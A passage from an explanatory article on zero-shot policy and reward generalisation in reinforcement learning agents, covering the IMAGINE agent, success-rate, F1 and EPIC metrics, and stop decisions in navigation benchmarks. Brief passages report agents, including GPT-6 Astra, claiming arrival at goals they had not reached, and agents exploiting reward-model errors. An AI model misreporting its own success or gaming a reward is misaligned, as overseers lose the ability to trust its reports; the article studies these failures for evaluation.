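# Zero-shot policy generalisation and zero-shot reward generalisation in reinforcement learning agents

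## What does it mean for a policy, or a reward function, to generalise zero-shot?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated room or a robot's workbench, receives a number, called the reward, for the outcome, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. A trained agent usually does well at what it practised. Zero-shot generalisation means doing well at something it did not practise, without further training.

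Most work on zero-shot generalisation concerns behaviour, but an agent that pursues goals can learn both how to reach a goal and how to tell success from failure. Either ability can carry over to an unfamiliar goal without the other. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch et al., 2020) gives each ability a name, and its small simulated world is a convenient place to learn the terms.

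### An agent and a red tree

The world, Playground, is a flat square. The agent is a disc with a gripper. Each scene holds three objects, each red, blue or green, drawn from 32 types such as dog, cactus, sofa and water.

The *state*, s, is a list of numbers that describes the scene at one moment: where the agent is, whether its gripper is closed, and the type, position, colour and size of every object. An *action*, a, combines a short move in the plane with a command to the gripper. The *dynamics* are the rules by which actions change the state. For instance, closing the gripper on an object picks it up, and bringing water to a plant makes the plant grow. Formally, the dynamics are a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, since they can involve chance. An *episode* is one attempt, from a fresh scene to the last permitted step.

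A goal, g, is a short sentence such as "grasp red tree". The agent's *policy* is the learned rule π(s, g) that maps the situation, s, and the goal to an action. Researchers call such a policy goal-conditioned because one rule serves all the goals, and its action in a given situation depends on the goal.

In most reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function by hand. IMAGINE, Colas and colleagues' agent in Playground, has to learn its own. Its *learned reward function* R(s, g), which many papers would call a reward model, is a classifier that takes a state and a goal and returns 1 if the state achieves the goal and 0 if it does not. Its training examples come from a "social partner", a program that stands in for a parent and, at the end of each episode, lists in sentences what the agent has just achieved. Each sentence on the list becomes a positive example for that final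 state, and each goal that the agent knows from earlier episodes but that is not on the list becomes a negative one.

Now suppose the agent hears its partner describe other red things and trees of other colours, but never hears "red" and "tree" in the same sentence. "Grasp red tree" is then a *held-out goal*, one that the experimenters keep out of training and use only for testing. The phrase is new to the agent, but a red tree may well have appeared in some training scene as a background object.

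At test time, the agent receives the sentence in a scene that contains a red tree. An experimenter can check whether the agent picks up the tree, and whether R returns 1 when the gripper holds a red tree and 0 when it holds a red door or a green tree.

### Three definitions

Colas and colleagues define *policy zero-shot generalisation* as a policy achieving a new goal without any further training.

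*Reward zero-shot generalisation* means that the learned reward function R correctly indicates whether the agent has achieved a held-out goal. As with the policy, R receives no further training and no labelled examples of that goal.

*Behavioural adaptation*, or policy n-shot generalisation, combines the two. The agent sets itself the held-out goal, practises it, scores its own attempts with R, and updates its policy on those scores. The policy's improvement is not zero-shot, because it trains on the new goal (the n refers to this practice). The reward function still generalises zero-shot, because the agent receives no outside supervision while practising. As Colas and colleagues point out, an agent can gain from practising a new goal only if its reward function already interprets that goal correctly.

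Policy zero-shot generalisation is by far the most common of these meanings. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the field by it. A researcher trains a policy on one collection of environments and evaluates it on another, with no additional training in the test environments and no data from them. A policy with memory may still adapt within a single test episode. The experimenter specifies the reward function as part of the environment, so the question of whether it generalises cannot arise. The survey uses "reward function variation" to mean that the task differs between training and test, not that a learned reward function has to generalise to something new.

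### New states, new goals, changed dynamics

"Unfamiliar" covers several things, and a claim about generalisation is not worth much until it specifies which.

The mildest kind of novelty is a new *state*. Playground generates every scene afresh, so even when the agent pursues a goal it has practised many times, it meets a new combination of object positions, sizes and shades. Success on training goals therefore measures generalisation to new states. Success on held-out goals measures generalisation to both new states and new goals, so an experimenter has to compare the two success rates to see how much the new goals reduce success. Kirk and colleagues point out that older work in reinforcement learning used "generalisation" for new states within a single environment. Newer work trains and tests on different sets of environments. For example, the standard protocol for the Procgen suite of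 video games trains a policy on 200 generated levels of a game and tests it on the full range of levels.

New *goals* vary in how much the agent can infer from training. "Grasp red tree" is an example of what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, in which every factor takes a value from training but the combination is new. Colas and colleagues also removed the word "flower" from every training sentence. In "Grasp red flower", the colour is still a clue. "Grasp any flower" has no such clue, so the agent could succeed only by elimination, matching the one unknown word to the one unknown kind of object. All three goals are new by the definitions above, but the last requires something close to a guess.

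A test goal can also involve *changed dynamics*. In Playground, animals grow when given food or water, but plants grow only when given water. An agent that has learned "grow" from animals alone may fully understand the goal "grow any plant" and still bring food. Colas and colleagues argue that even the best possible zero-shot transfer would bring food and water equally often, because nothing in the training could favour either.

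*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) uses a thermostat example to distinguish a change in goal from a change in dynamics. An agent learns to run a thermostat in a block of flats with a target of 22 °C. Lowering the target to 18 °C in the same building changes only the task, while moving the agent to an office building with the original target changes only the dynamics, because the office warms and cools differently.

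The thermostat also suggests why the move might affect a policy and a reward function differently. The policy has to learn a new building, but the test for whether the room is at 22 °C stays the same. Likewise, whether a plant has grown doesn't depend on what made it grow. The state must, however, contain the information needed to judge this. A single snapshot cannot distinguish a plant that has grown from one that was already large, so the state in Playground also records how the scene has changed since the start of the episode.

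Kirk and colleagues add a further kind of change, to what the agent observes, such as different colours or another camera angle. Their catalogue of 55 test environments gives an idea of what the field has studied. The starting state varies in 42, the observations in 29, the reward in 20 and the dynamics in 19, and none varies the reward alone. They attribute this partly to convenience, since rearranging or repainting a scene is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics or finding a way to tell the agent about a new task.

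### Four combinations

In any attempt at a goal, an agent can be right or wrong both in how it acts and in how it judges the attempt. For example, a person might be sent to the shop for coriander, which looks a lot like flat-leaf parsley.

| | Judges rightly | Judges wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts rightly** | Picks up coriander, recognises it and goes home | Picks up coriander, takes it for parsley and keeps searching |
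| **Acts wrongly** | Finds only parsley, and knows that it is not coriander | Picks up parsley and ticks coriander off the list |

All four cases can occur in Playground. For example, an agent might move to the red tree and grasp it, and R might correctly return 1. The agent might also grasp the tree but have R wrongly return 0. Or it might end the episode with an empty gripper, and R might correctly return 0.

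Or the gripper might close on a red door while R returns 1 for "grasp red tree". This state is a *false positive*, meaning that the learned reward function classifies the state as a success when it is not one. We can say that the agent fails but "believes" it has succeeded, as long as we mean only that the reward function misclassifies the state in this way.

The table describes single attempts. Across a set of goals, both abilities are matters of degree, and one agent's attempts can fall into all four cells.

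### Reward, true criterion and value

The *true criterion* is the test that experimenters use to decide whether a goal has been achieved, either in code or by asking people to judge. They evaluate both the policy and the learned reward function against it. In Playground, the true criterion is code that checks the state for what the agent is holding and what has grown. The agent hears the results for training goals through the partner's sentences. The partner stays silent about held-out goals, so the experimenters use those results only for evaluation.

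The learned reward function is an estimate of this criterion, fitted to examples. Papers call both "reward", so "the agent maximised its reward" can describe a success or a failure, depending on which one the writer means.

People also confuse the reward function with the *value function*, but the difference directly affects what can transfer. Both take a state and return a number. The reward function R(s, g) indicates whether the current state achieves the goal, while a value function estimates how much reward the agent will collect from that state onward if it keeps to its policy. IMAGINE also has a value function, the critic Q(s, a, g), which estimates future reward after a given action, and training uses it to improve the policy.

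Forecasts of this kind usually multiply a reward by a discount factor, say 0.9, for each step of delay. Suppose the agent needs three steps to grasp the red tree, the grasp earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends there. The reward arrives two steps after the first action, so the value of that action is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the ground is sticky and the same trip takes six steps, the value falls to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the ground is normal but the agent's policy takes it to the sofa after the first step and it never grasps the tree, the value is 0. In all three cases, the reward for a state with the red tree in the gripper is still 1.

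Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, rely on the general form of this observation. Fix a policy, and let M(s, a, s′) be the number of future visits to state s′ that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × r(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′ and r(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′. In the example M is 0.81 for the state with the tree in the gripper, r is 1 there, and every other term is zero. The policy and the dynamics sit entirely inside M. The reward sits entirely inside r. Change the physics, or change how the agent behaves, and a correct value function becomes incorrect, while a correct reward function stays correct.

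But that is a statement about correct functions. A *learned* R is trained on states the agent visited under one set of dynamics and the policies it had at the time, so it may well be wrong on states that training never produced. The formula gives a reason to expect judgement to transfer across changes of dynamics, but experiments are needed to show whether it does in a given case.

### The other meaning of "zero-shot RL"

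A search for "zero-shot reinforcement learning" mostly turns up work on a different problem. As Touati and colleagues use the term, an agent first explores an environment, or learns from a record of someone else's exploration, without any reward. It is then given a reward function and must immediately produce a good policy for it, with no further learning or planning.

As the formula above shows, an agent that has already learned M for many policies only has to multiply in a new reward. One family of methods, *successor features*, describes each state by a few numerical features and learns how much of each feature a policy will accumulate in future. Given a reward, the agent uses linear regression to express it as a weighted sum of the features, then uses the weights to choose a policy. That policy is optimal if the reward is exactly such a sum and the learning was exact. The *forward-backward*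 method doesn't require choosing features beforehand. It learns two sets of numbers whose product approximates M, one for the agent's current state and action and the other for the states it might reach. Touati and colleagues report that, with good exploration data, this method reached 85% of the score of agents trained on each task's reward in the ordinary way.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) defines the setting as a family of problems with identical states, actions and dynamics that differ only in their reward. Goal-reaching is a special case, in which each reward corresponds to a goal state.

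This is policy generalisation across rewards. The reward at test time is given and correct by definition, and the agent has to maximise it rather than infer it. Sometimes the agent receives the reward only as a sample of labelled states (up to 10,000 in Jeen's experiments), and the regression extends those labels to the rest of the environment. This generalises the reward, but not zero-shot, because the labels come from the test task. Touati and colleagues call this version few-shot and reserve "truly zero-shot" for a reward given as an explicit function.

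Behaviour is also called zero-shot when no one supplies a reward. In *RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the agent receives an instruction in plain language. A video model generates frames of what carrying it out might look like, a matching step replaces each frame with the most similar real observation from the agent's own data, and a pretrained agent of the kind just described computes a policy that imitates the resulting sequence. Sikchi and colleagues present this as an alternative to using a vision-language model as the reward function, arguing that agents can exploit that model's errors. The behaviour is zero-shot, but none of the three steps evaluates whether the agent has carried out the instruction.

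## How can acting and judging be measured separately?

Measuring how well an agent acts requires running it, while measuring how well it judges requires states whose correct labels are known. These states can come from the agent itself, another agent or a person, and their source affects the result more than one might expect.

### Success rate

The usual measure of acting is the *success rate*. The experimenter runs the policy n times on a held-out goal g, each time from a fresh scene, and applies the true criterion to the outcome:

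SR(g) = (number of episodes that meet the true criterion) / n

Colas and colleagues run 30 episodes per goal. If the policy's chance of success is p, the success rate measured over n episodes has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to luck) of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 30, this is √(0.25/30), or about 0.09, so a policy that succeeds half the time will quite often score 0.4 or 0.6. The difference between the measured rates for two such goals has a standard error of about 0.13, so goals measured at 0.6 and 0.45 may be equally hard.

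Averaging over goals reduces sampling error. Playground's 64 held-out goals give 1,920 episodes per agent and a standard error of roughly 0.01. Variation between agents is then the larger source of uncertainty. Colas and colleagues trained ten copies of IMAGINE from different random starting points, and the copies' success rates on held-out goals had a standard deviation of about 0.1. Training more agents reduces this uncertainty, but running more test episodes does not. Results by type of goal are more informative than the overall average, because 44 of the 64 goals are variations on growing a plant, and an agent that fails at everything else can still have a respectable average.

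### Precision, recall and F1

The learned reward function R is a classifier, so experimenters score it the way they score other classifiers. They give it a set of labelled states for a goal and count the true positives (TP, successes that R accepts), the false positives (FP, failures that R accepts) and the false negatives (FN, successes that R rejects). Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

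F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of states accepted by R that are successes, and recall is the share of successes that R accepts. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. A function with precision 1.0 and recall 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55.

F1 is more informative than plain accuracy, though less simple, because most states do not achieve a given goal. If 1% of the test states are successes, a function that always returns 0 is 99% accurate but has an F1 of 0.

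An agent's success rate and its reward function's F1 can't be compared directly, even though both run from 0 to 1. If both are 0.8, it doesn't follow that the agent acts as well as it judges, because the two measures have different baselines. An untrained policy will hardly ever pick up a red tree by chance, so its success rate is close to 0. A reward function that returns 1 for every state has also learned nothing, but its F1 is 0.67 if half of the test states are successes. Reward functions with the same F1 can also make different errors. A function with an F1 of 0.8 might accept every success but be wrong in a third of its acceptances, or it might never accept a failure but miss a third of the successes. These two functions would have very different effects on a policy that trained on them.

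It is safer to compare results on the same measure. An experimenter can compare F1 on training goals with F1 on held-out goals, and do the same with success rate. They can also compare two agents on one measure, using the same test data.

### Where the test trajectories come from

Using the same test data matters because F1 depends heavily on how many successes the data contain. For example, a reward function that accepts every success and wrongly accepts 10% of failures could be scored on two sets of 1,000 attempts, one from a competent policy and one from a weak policy.

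| Test set | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 successes, 500 failures | 500 | 50 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 10 successes, 990 failures | 10 | 99 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The reward function R is the same in both rows. In the second, it gives 109 rewards, but only 10 of them (9%) are correct. The weak policy would learn from these rewards if it practised this goal using R. To reach an F1 of 0.95 on the second set, R would have to wrongly accept only about one failure in a thousand, instead of one in ten.

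In practice the 10% would not stay fixed either. An empty gripper is easier to reject as a failure than a gripper holding a red door, and a half-trained policy probably produces more of the harder failures than a random one does. So a score on trajectories the agent did not produce can be too high or too low, and it is hard to tell which without checking.

In *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, a companion paper to the IMAGINE work, Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020) wanted to study the reward function on its own. They first collected 50,000 trajectories from a policy that took random actions, but these contained very few successes for some goals, and a reward function trained on them performed poorly. They replaced the data with 50,000 trajectories from an agent that had already learned to act. This fixed the training problem, but it means the F1 scores measure how well the reward function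 judges a fairly competent agent's behaviour. Colas and colleagues likewise score every run on one fixed dataset from a separately trained policy, which keeps the comparison between runs fair. They caution that these scores may not describe how the reward function generalises while it trains alongside its own policy.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) raises a further concern about test sets in general. A good score shows only that the reward function is accurate on the test set's distribution of states, and a policy that starts to maximise that reward will visit different states.

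An F1 score therefore means little unless the paper states whose trajectories it was computed on. Ideally, papers would report two scores. One would be computed on data with many successes and failures, to show whether R can tell them apart. The other would be computed on the agent's own attempts, to show how useful R's rewards are to that agent.

### Pairing the results goal by goal

Even with good data, separate averages for acting and judging cannot show whether the agent judges well on the goals where it acts badly. Suppose that, of ten held-out goals, the policy reliably achieves five and R reliably judges five. If R judges the same five, it cannot reliably judge any goal the policy fails at. If R judges the other five, it could score the agent's practice on every goal the policy fails at, yet the averages would be the same. If R reliably judges eight of the ten, those eight must include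 at least three of the five failed goals, but the exact number depends on which eight they are.

So the experimenter should record both results for each goal and sort the goals into the four cells by whether the agent acts correctly and whether it judges correctly. Sorting them requires a cut-off for what counts as "reliably", and with 30 episodes per goal, goals close to the cut-off will sometimes end up in the wrong cell.

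Recall is harder to measure for a goal that the policy never achieves. The agent's own episodes contain no successes at that goal, so recall on them is undefined. The experimenter can still count how many of the failures R accepts, but has to get successes from elsewhere, for example by running a better policy or by putting the red tree in the gripper in a simulator. These goals are also the most interesting ones, because the agent might be able to recognise success at them even though it can't achieve it.

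### The stop action

Robot navigation offers a natural experiment because its standard score requires the agent to act and judge at once. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports a working group's consensus on how to test agents that move through buildings. Some earlier studies ended an episode and counted it as a success as soon as the agent came close enough to its goal. The working group objected that an agent might stumble on the goal without understanding that it had arrived, and recommended that the agent end the episode itself with a special action, called DONE or STOP. The experimenter measures the distance to the goal at that moment, "not at some favorable preceding time during the episode", so an agent that reaches its goal but wanders off before ending the episode fails.

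*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) uses the same rule for tasks in which an agent has to find an object, and treats the stop action as a sign that the agent "believes" it has reached the object.

The rule is sensible for a robot that has to be useful, but it means the success rate can't be used to distinguish an agent that navigates badly from one that doesn't recognise its destination. Researchers therefore also report *oracle success*, the share of episodes in which the agent was close enough to the goal at any point. Every success is also an oracle success, so the difference between the two rates is the share of episodes in which the agent got close enough to the goal but still failed.

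One widely used benchmark, R2R-CE, gives the agent a written route description in a simulated building that it has never seen. The agent moves in steps of 25 cm and turns of 15°, and has to stop within 3 m of the goal. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) trained a small vision-language model for this task and tested it on all 1,839 test episodes. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, with no navigation-specific training, on a standard subset of 100 episodes. It also lists results for many earlier systems, including CA-Nav and two that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, LaViRA and SmartWay. *Relative success* in the last column is success divided by oracle success.

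| System | Episodes | Oracle success | Success | Relative success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (highest reasoning setting) | 100 | 83.7% | 81.3% | 0.97 |
| AlphaNav | 1,839 | 62.2% | 53.3% | 0.86 |
| LaViRA with GPT-4o | 100 | 43.3% | 36.0% | 0.83 |
| SmartWay with GPT-4o | 100 | 51.0% | 29.0% | 0.57 |
| CA-Nav | 1,839 | 48.0% | 25.3% | 0.53 |

SmartWay passed through the goal area more often than LaViRA but finished there less often, so it looks like the worse navigator on success rate alone. These differences are about as large as the sampling error on 100 episodes, so the ranking may be luck. CA-Nav finished elsewhere in nearly half the episodes in which it reached the goal area, which is too many to be luck. GPT-6 Astra rarely did this. However, Dai and colleagues found arrival claims that did not match the agent's final position. Outcomes also varied across six evaluations for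 30 of the 100 tasks, so one attempt per task would have been a poor guide to performance on any single goal.

*What Should a Navigator Remember?* (2026) uses relative success to measure correct stopping once the agent has reached the goal region, but warns that it cannot separate errors in perception, progress tracking and the stop decision itself. Oracle success does not measure acting alone either, because an agent can raise it by wandering. In *C²Nav* (2026), removing one component of a navigation system raised oracle success from 41% to 43% but lowered success from 31% to 26%.

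Oracle success also misses one kind of bad judgement, which is stopping too early. The agent's path ends there, so the episode counts as one in which it never reached the goal. *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines oracle success as the success rate under an ideal stop policy, but the two are not quite the same. When Karim and colleagues gave one trained AlphaNav model an ideal stop rule, its success rate rose from 53.6% to 72.5%, about ten points above AlphaNav's average oracle success, probably because the rule also kept the agent walking in episodes where it would have stopped short. Bad stopping lowers AlphaNav's success rate by about 9 points if measured by the gap between success and oracle success, but by 19 if measured with the ideal stop rule.

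The stop action can also fill the four cells. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra for 50 episodes in a workflow that checks each proposed stop before accepting it. It also counted the episodes in which the agent ran out of permitted actions while within 3 m of the goal.

| | Stop accepted | No stop accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Ends within 3 m of the goal** | 18 | 8 |
| **Ends elsewhere** | 3 | 21 |

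The success rate is 52% (26 of 50) if the agent only has to arrive, and 36% (18 of 50) if it also has to stop. Treating an accepted stop as a judgement of success gives a precision of 0.86 (18/21), a recall of 0.69 (18/26) and an F1 of 0.77. In one of the eight unrecognised arrivals, the agent finished 0.68 m from the goal while still issuing a command to move forward. The workflow's checks also affect these figures, so the figures do not measure the model's judgement alone.

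An agent can also stop without claiming to have arrived. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) classifies each agent's closing self-assessment as a claim of success, a gamble or an admission of failure, and compares it with the agent's true distance from the goal. One agent claimed success 3.99 m from its goal, just outside the limit. Another stopped 10.13 m away, but its self-assessment was a gamble. Scoring only the stop action would count both as the same mistake. The paper attributes five of 18 failures to the stop decision. In one of these, the agent passed within 3 m of the goal, crossed a hall and stopped 3.62 m away.

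### Replacing one part at a time

AlphaNav's ideal stop rule is an example of a *substitution test*, which replaces one part of the system with a perfect version to see whether the failures go away. Karim and colleagues also gave perfect inputs to the fixed program that turns the model's predictions into movements, and it succeeded in 99.7% of episodes, so movement is not the problem. About 19 percentage points of the model's shortfall come from stopping, and most of the remaining 27 come from working out where to go.

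If an agent trains on a learned reward, the experimenter can replace either the reward or the learner. One option is to train the same learner on the true criterion. The other is to keep the learned reward but replace the learner with an *exact planner*, an algorithm that uses full knowledge of the dynamics to compute the best possible behaviour for a given reward.

| Replacement | If the failure disappears | If the failure remains |
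|---|---|---|
| True criterion in place of the learned reward | The learned reward was at fault | The learner fails even with perfect judgement |
| Exact planner in place of the learner | The learner was at fault | The learned reward favours the wrong states |

If the reward and the learner are both faulty, replacing only one will not cure the failure, so both tests are worth running. Exact planning is practical only in small worlds with known dynamics. These tests diagnose a failure rather than measure zero-shot performance, because they let the learner or planner work on the held-out goal.

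Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) report results in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that can serve as a test of the first kind. In their maze, a point has to go round a wall to reach a goal. They trained the same learning algorithm on the true reward and on four learned rewards, nine times each, and scored every resulting policy by the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better. Training on the true reward gave −5.19. Two learned rewards, one fitted to numerical reward labels and the other to comparisons between trajectories, gave −5.47 and −5.57. The other two gave −27.3 and −30.7. They came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations while training a policy alongside it. Since the algorithm could solve the maze when trained on the true reward, the low scores were due to those two learned rewards.

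The policies that were learned alongside the two bad rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Anyone who looked only at those policies would have concluded that the rewards were good. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the moves those policies made, but not on the moves a new policy makes while learning from scratch.

Replacing the policy without affecting the reward function is harder. Colas and colleagues kept the design of IMAGINE's reward function but swapped in a policy network that processes the whole scene at once instead of object by object. Success on held-out goals fell from 0.76 to 0.16. But the reward function trains on states that the policy reaches, so a worse policy may also have made the reward function worse.

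### Comparing reward functions directly

Gleave and colleagues object to judging a learned reward by the behaviour it produces, because a good reward looks bad when training fails, and successful training can make a bad reward look good. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

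Their alternative, the *EPIC distance* (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares a learned reward with the true one without training a policy. Rewards that look very different can have the same best policy, so subtracting one from the other state by state would not work. For example, an agent might be rewarded only for holding the red tree, or it might also gain a little for each step towards the tree and lose it again for each step away. The second reward is an example of *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Over a long run these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

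EPIC first removes the shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving s, it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels it. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

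EPIC = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and positive scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. The formula doesn't involve the dynamics. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by behaving optimally for the learned reward, even under different dynamics, provided the chosen transitions cover those the optimal policies would make. In the maze, with transitions from random behaviour, the two good learned rewards had distances of 0.04 and 0.07, and the two bad ones 0.57 and 0.78.

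The distance can miss a serious flaw in a reward function if the test trajectories rarely reach the states where the flaw appears. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Mirage had a distance of 0.017 when measured on random behaviour, lower than any of the learned rewards, and 0.00005 when measured on an expert's behaviour. Only a mixture of expert and random behaviour visited the spot often enough to reveal the problem, with a distance of 0.40. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Like F1, the distance depends on the test trajectories, and it also changes with the share of successes. For the reward function in the base-rate example, the distance formula without the shaping step gives 0.22 on the balanced test set and 0.60 on the weak policy's attempts.

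The standardising step has also drawn objections. Because it draws S and S′ independently, it evaluates the learned reward on impossible transitions, such as jumping across the maze in one move. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the reward is inaccurate on these transitions because they lie outside its training data. The paper's own distance uses the environment's dynamics to avoid this. Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's guarantee is too weak, since it covers only optimal policies, and they propose a family of distances that bounds the worst-case loss from above and below for any pair of policies. Those distances also depend on the dynamics. An experimenter testing whether judgement survives a change of dynamics would therefore have to recompute either kind of distance for each new environment, whereas EPIC is meant to cover all of them with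 one number.

All these distances need a true reward to compare with. Benchmarks have one, but Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that it is rarely available elsewhere. They suggest comparing learned rewards with each other and giving more credence to a large group of similar rewards produced by several methods. That seems reasonable when the methods used different data, but rewards learned from the same examples could easily share a mistake.

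## What happened when both were measured in the same agent?

The distinction between policy and reward zero-shot generalisation comes from the IMAGINE study, whose main aim was to build an agent that makes up its own goals, as children do when they play. Colas and colleagues took the idea partly from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that small children who talk to themselves during play are using language to invent plans. Nobody tells the agent whether it has achieved a goal it invented, so the researchers needed to know how well its reward function and its policy each work on unfamiliar goals.

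### The goals and the partner

Playground has 32 types of object: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture and two supplies (water and food). Every goal starts with one of three verbs. "Go" is followed by a region of the square, as in "go bottom left". "Grasp" works with any object, and "grow" only with animals and plants. A "grasp" or "grow" goal may specify a type of object ("grasp red cat"), a category ("grow any animal") or only a colour ("grasp any blue thing"). The grammar produces 256 achievable goals. Colas and colleagues used 192 for training and held out the other 64.

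The social partner, which lists the agent's achievements at the end of each episode, also sets up the scene at the start. The agent announces its goal, and the partner adds the objects needed to make it possible. For "grasp red cat", it adds a red cat. For a goal that begins with "grow", it also adds a supply, which Colas and colleagues describe as water or food for an animal and water for a plant. Random objects fill the remaining places.

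### How the reward function and the policy learn

The agent receives its goal as a sentence, which a *language encoder* turns into a list of 100 numbers. The encoder is a small recurrent network, which reads the sentence one word at a time. The reward function and the policy both use its output, so an encoding error affects both. Only the reward function's training changes the encoder, so the policy relies on a representation of language learned for classifying outcomes.

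The reward function R looks at each object separately. Its input for object i, written sᵢ, contains the features of the agent's body and of that object, along with how both have changed since the start of the episode. The goal determines a list of weights between 0 and 1, called an attention vector and written α, which R multiplies with sᵢ entry by entry. A network N then gives the object a score between 0 and 1, and R returns 1 if any object scores above 0.5:

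R(s, g) = 1 if N(sᵢ ⊙ α) > 0.5 for at least one object i, and 0 otherwise

The symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. Since N is the same network for every object, anything it learns from a red dog is also available when it scores a red tree.

R trains on the final states of episodes and updates once every 1,200 episodes. One example in five in each training batch is a success, so that failures don't crowd out the few successes on rare goals. The failures come only from goals that the partner has already described. The partner never confirms goals that the agent invents, so R would otherwise learn that invented goals always fail.

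The policy has a similar design, with its own attention vector β, but it adds up the results for all the objects before a last network, A, chooses the action:

π(s, g) = A(Σ P(sᵢ ⊙ β))

Here P is the network that processes each object, and the sum runs over the objects. The policy learns by *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, such as distances. DDPG trains the critic to predict future reward, all of which comes from R, and adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic predicts will earn more.

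Early in training the agent rarely achieves its goal, so it would have few rewards to learn from. IMAGINE addresses this with *hindsight relabelling*. If the agent tries to grasp a red cat but grasps a blue chair, the episode can still serve as a successful example of "grasp blue chair". The agent takes steps from its stored episodes, uses R to check a few dozen other goals for ones that the state achieves, and trains the policy as if it had been pursuing one of those. Errors in R can therefore affect the policy in two ways, by giving a wrong reward and by selecting the wrong goal to practise.

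In an early version of the study, Colas and colleagues tested whether this dependence limited the policy. Agents given a pretrained reward function that was almost perfect on training goals ended up about as successful as agents that learned the reward function as they went along. Errors in the learned reward function evidently weren't limiting the policy on the goals it practised. The comparison could not reveal errors on held-out goals, because the agents did not practise those goals.

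### Five types of held-out goal

Colas and colleagues chose the 64 held-out goals to test five kinds of generalisation. The last two columns show results for agents that had not practised invented goals.

| Type | Example | Goals | Policy | Reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New pairing of colour and object | Grasp red tree | 4 | Succeeds | Good |
| 2. Unknown word | Grasp red flower | 8 | Fails | Poor |
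| 3. New pairing of verb and category | Grasp any animal | 4 | Succeeds | Good |
| 4. New pairing of verb and object | Grasp any fly | 4 | Succeeds | Good |
| 5. Known verb, changed dynamics | Grow any plant | 44 | Succeeds about half the time | Good |

For types 1, 3 and 4, the agent has already encountered both parts of the goal in training and only has to combine them. For "grasp any fly", for example, it has grown flies and grasped many other things. "Grasp any animal" is slightly harder because the state doesn't label objects as animals. The agent has to learn from sentences such as "grow any animal" that the word covers lions, pigs and flies but not sofas. Both the policy and the reward function generalised to all three types.

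The policy and the reward function both failed on "flower". Colas and colleagues attribute this to the language encoder, since an unfamiliar word disturbs its representation of the whole sentence. Each word has its own input to the encoder, and no training sentence activates the input for "flower", so its connections presumably stay at their random starting values and add noise to "grasp" and "red" as well. Because the policy and the reward function share the encoder, one fault may explain both failures, which makes them weaker evidence than two independent failures would be.

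That leaves type 5 as the only type on which policy and reward generalisation clearly differed. Colas and colleagues asked an agent to grow a plant after it had learned to grow animals. It brought food and water equally often, although only water makes plants grow. Its reward function, however, was good at detecting whether the plant had grown.

The attention vectors of one trained agent fit the idea that judging whether an object grew doesn't require knowing what caused the growth. For "grow" goals, the reward function's vector weights the change in the object's size, while the policy's vector also emphasises the object's position, which the agent needs to reach it.

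### How the agent learned to bring water

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) show behavioural adaptation in videos on the project's web page. An agent first tries to grow a plant with food, which doesn't work, while an agent that has adapted brings water more often.

1. The agent invents the goal. It looks for known sentences that differ by one word, such as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", and treats the differing words as interchangeable. From "grasp green tree" it can then make "grow green tree". Colas and colleagues call this *goal imagination*.
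2. It practises the goal. Once imagination begins, the agent draws half of its goals from the invented ones. It brings the tree food in some episodes and water in others.
3. It gets no comment on the attempt from its partner, because "grow green tree" is a held-out goal.
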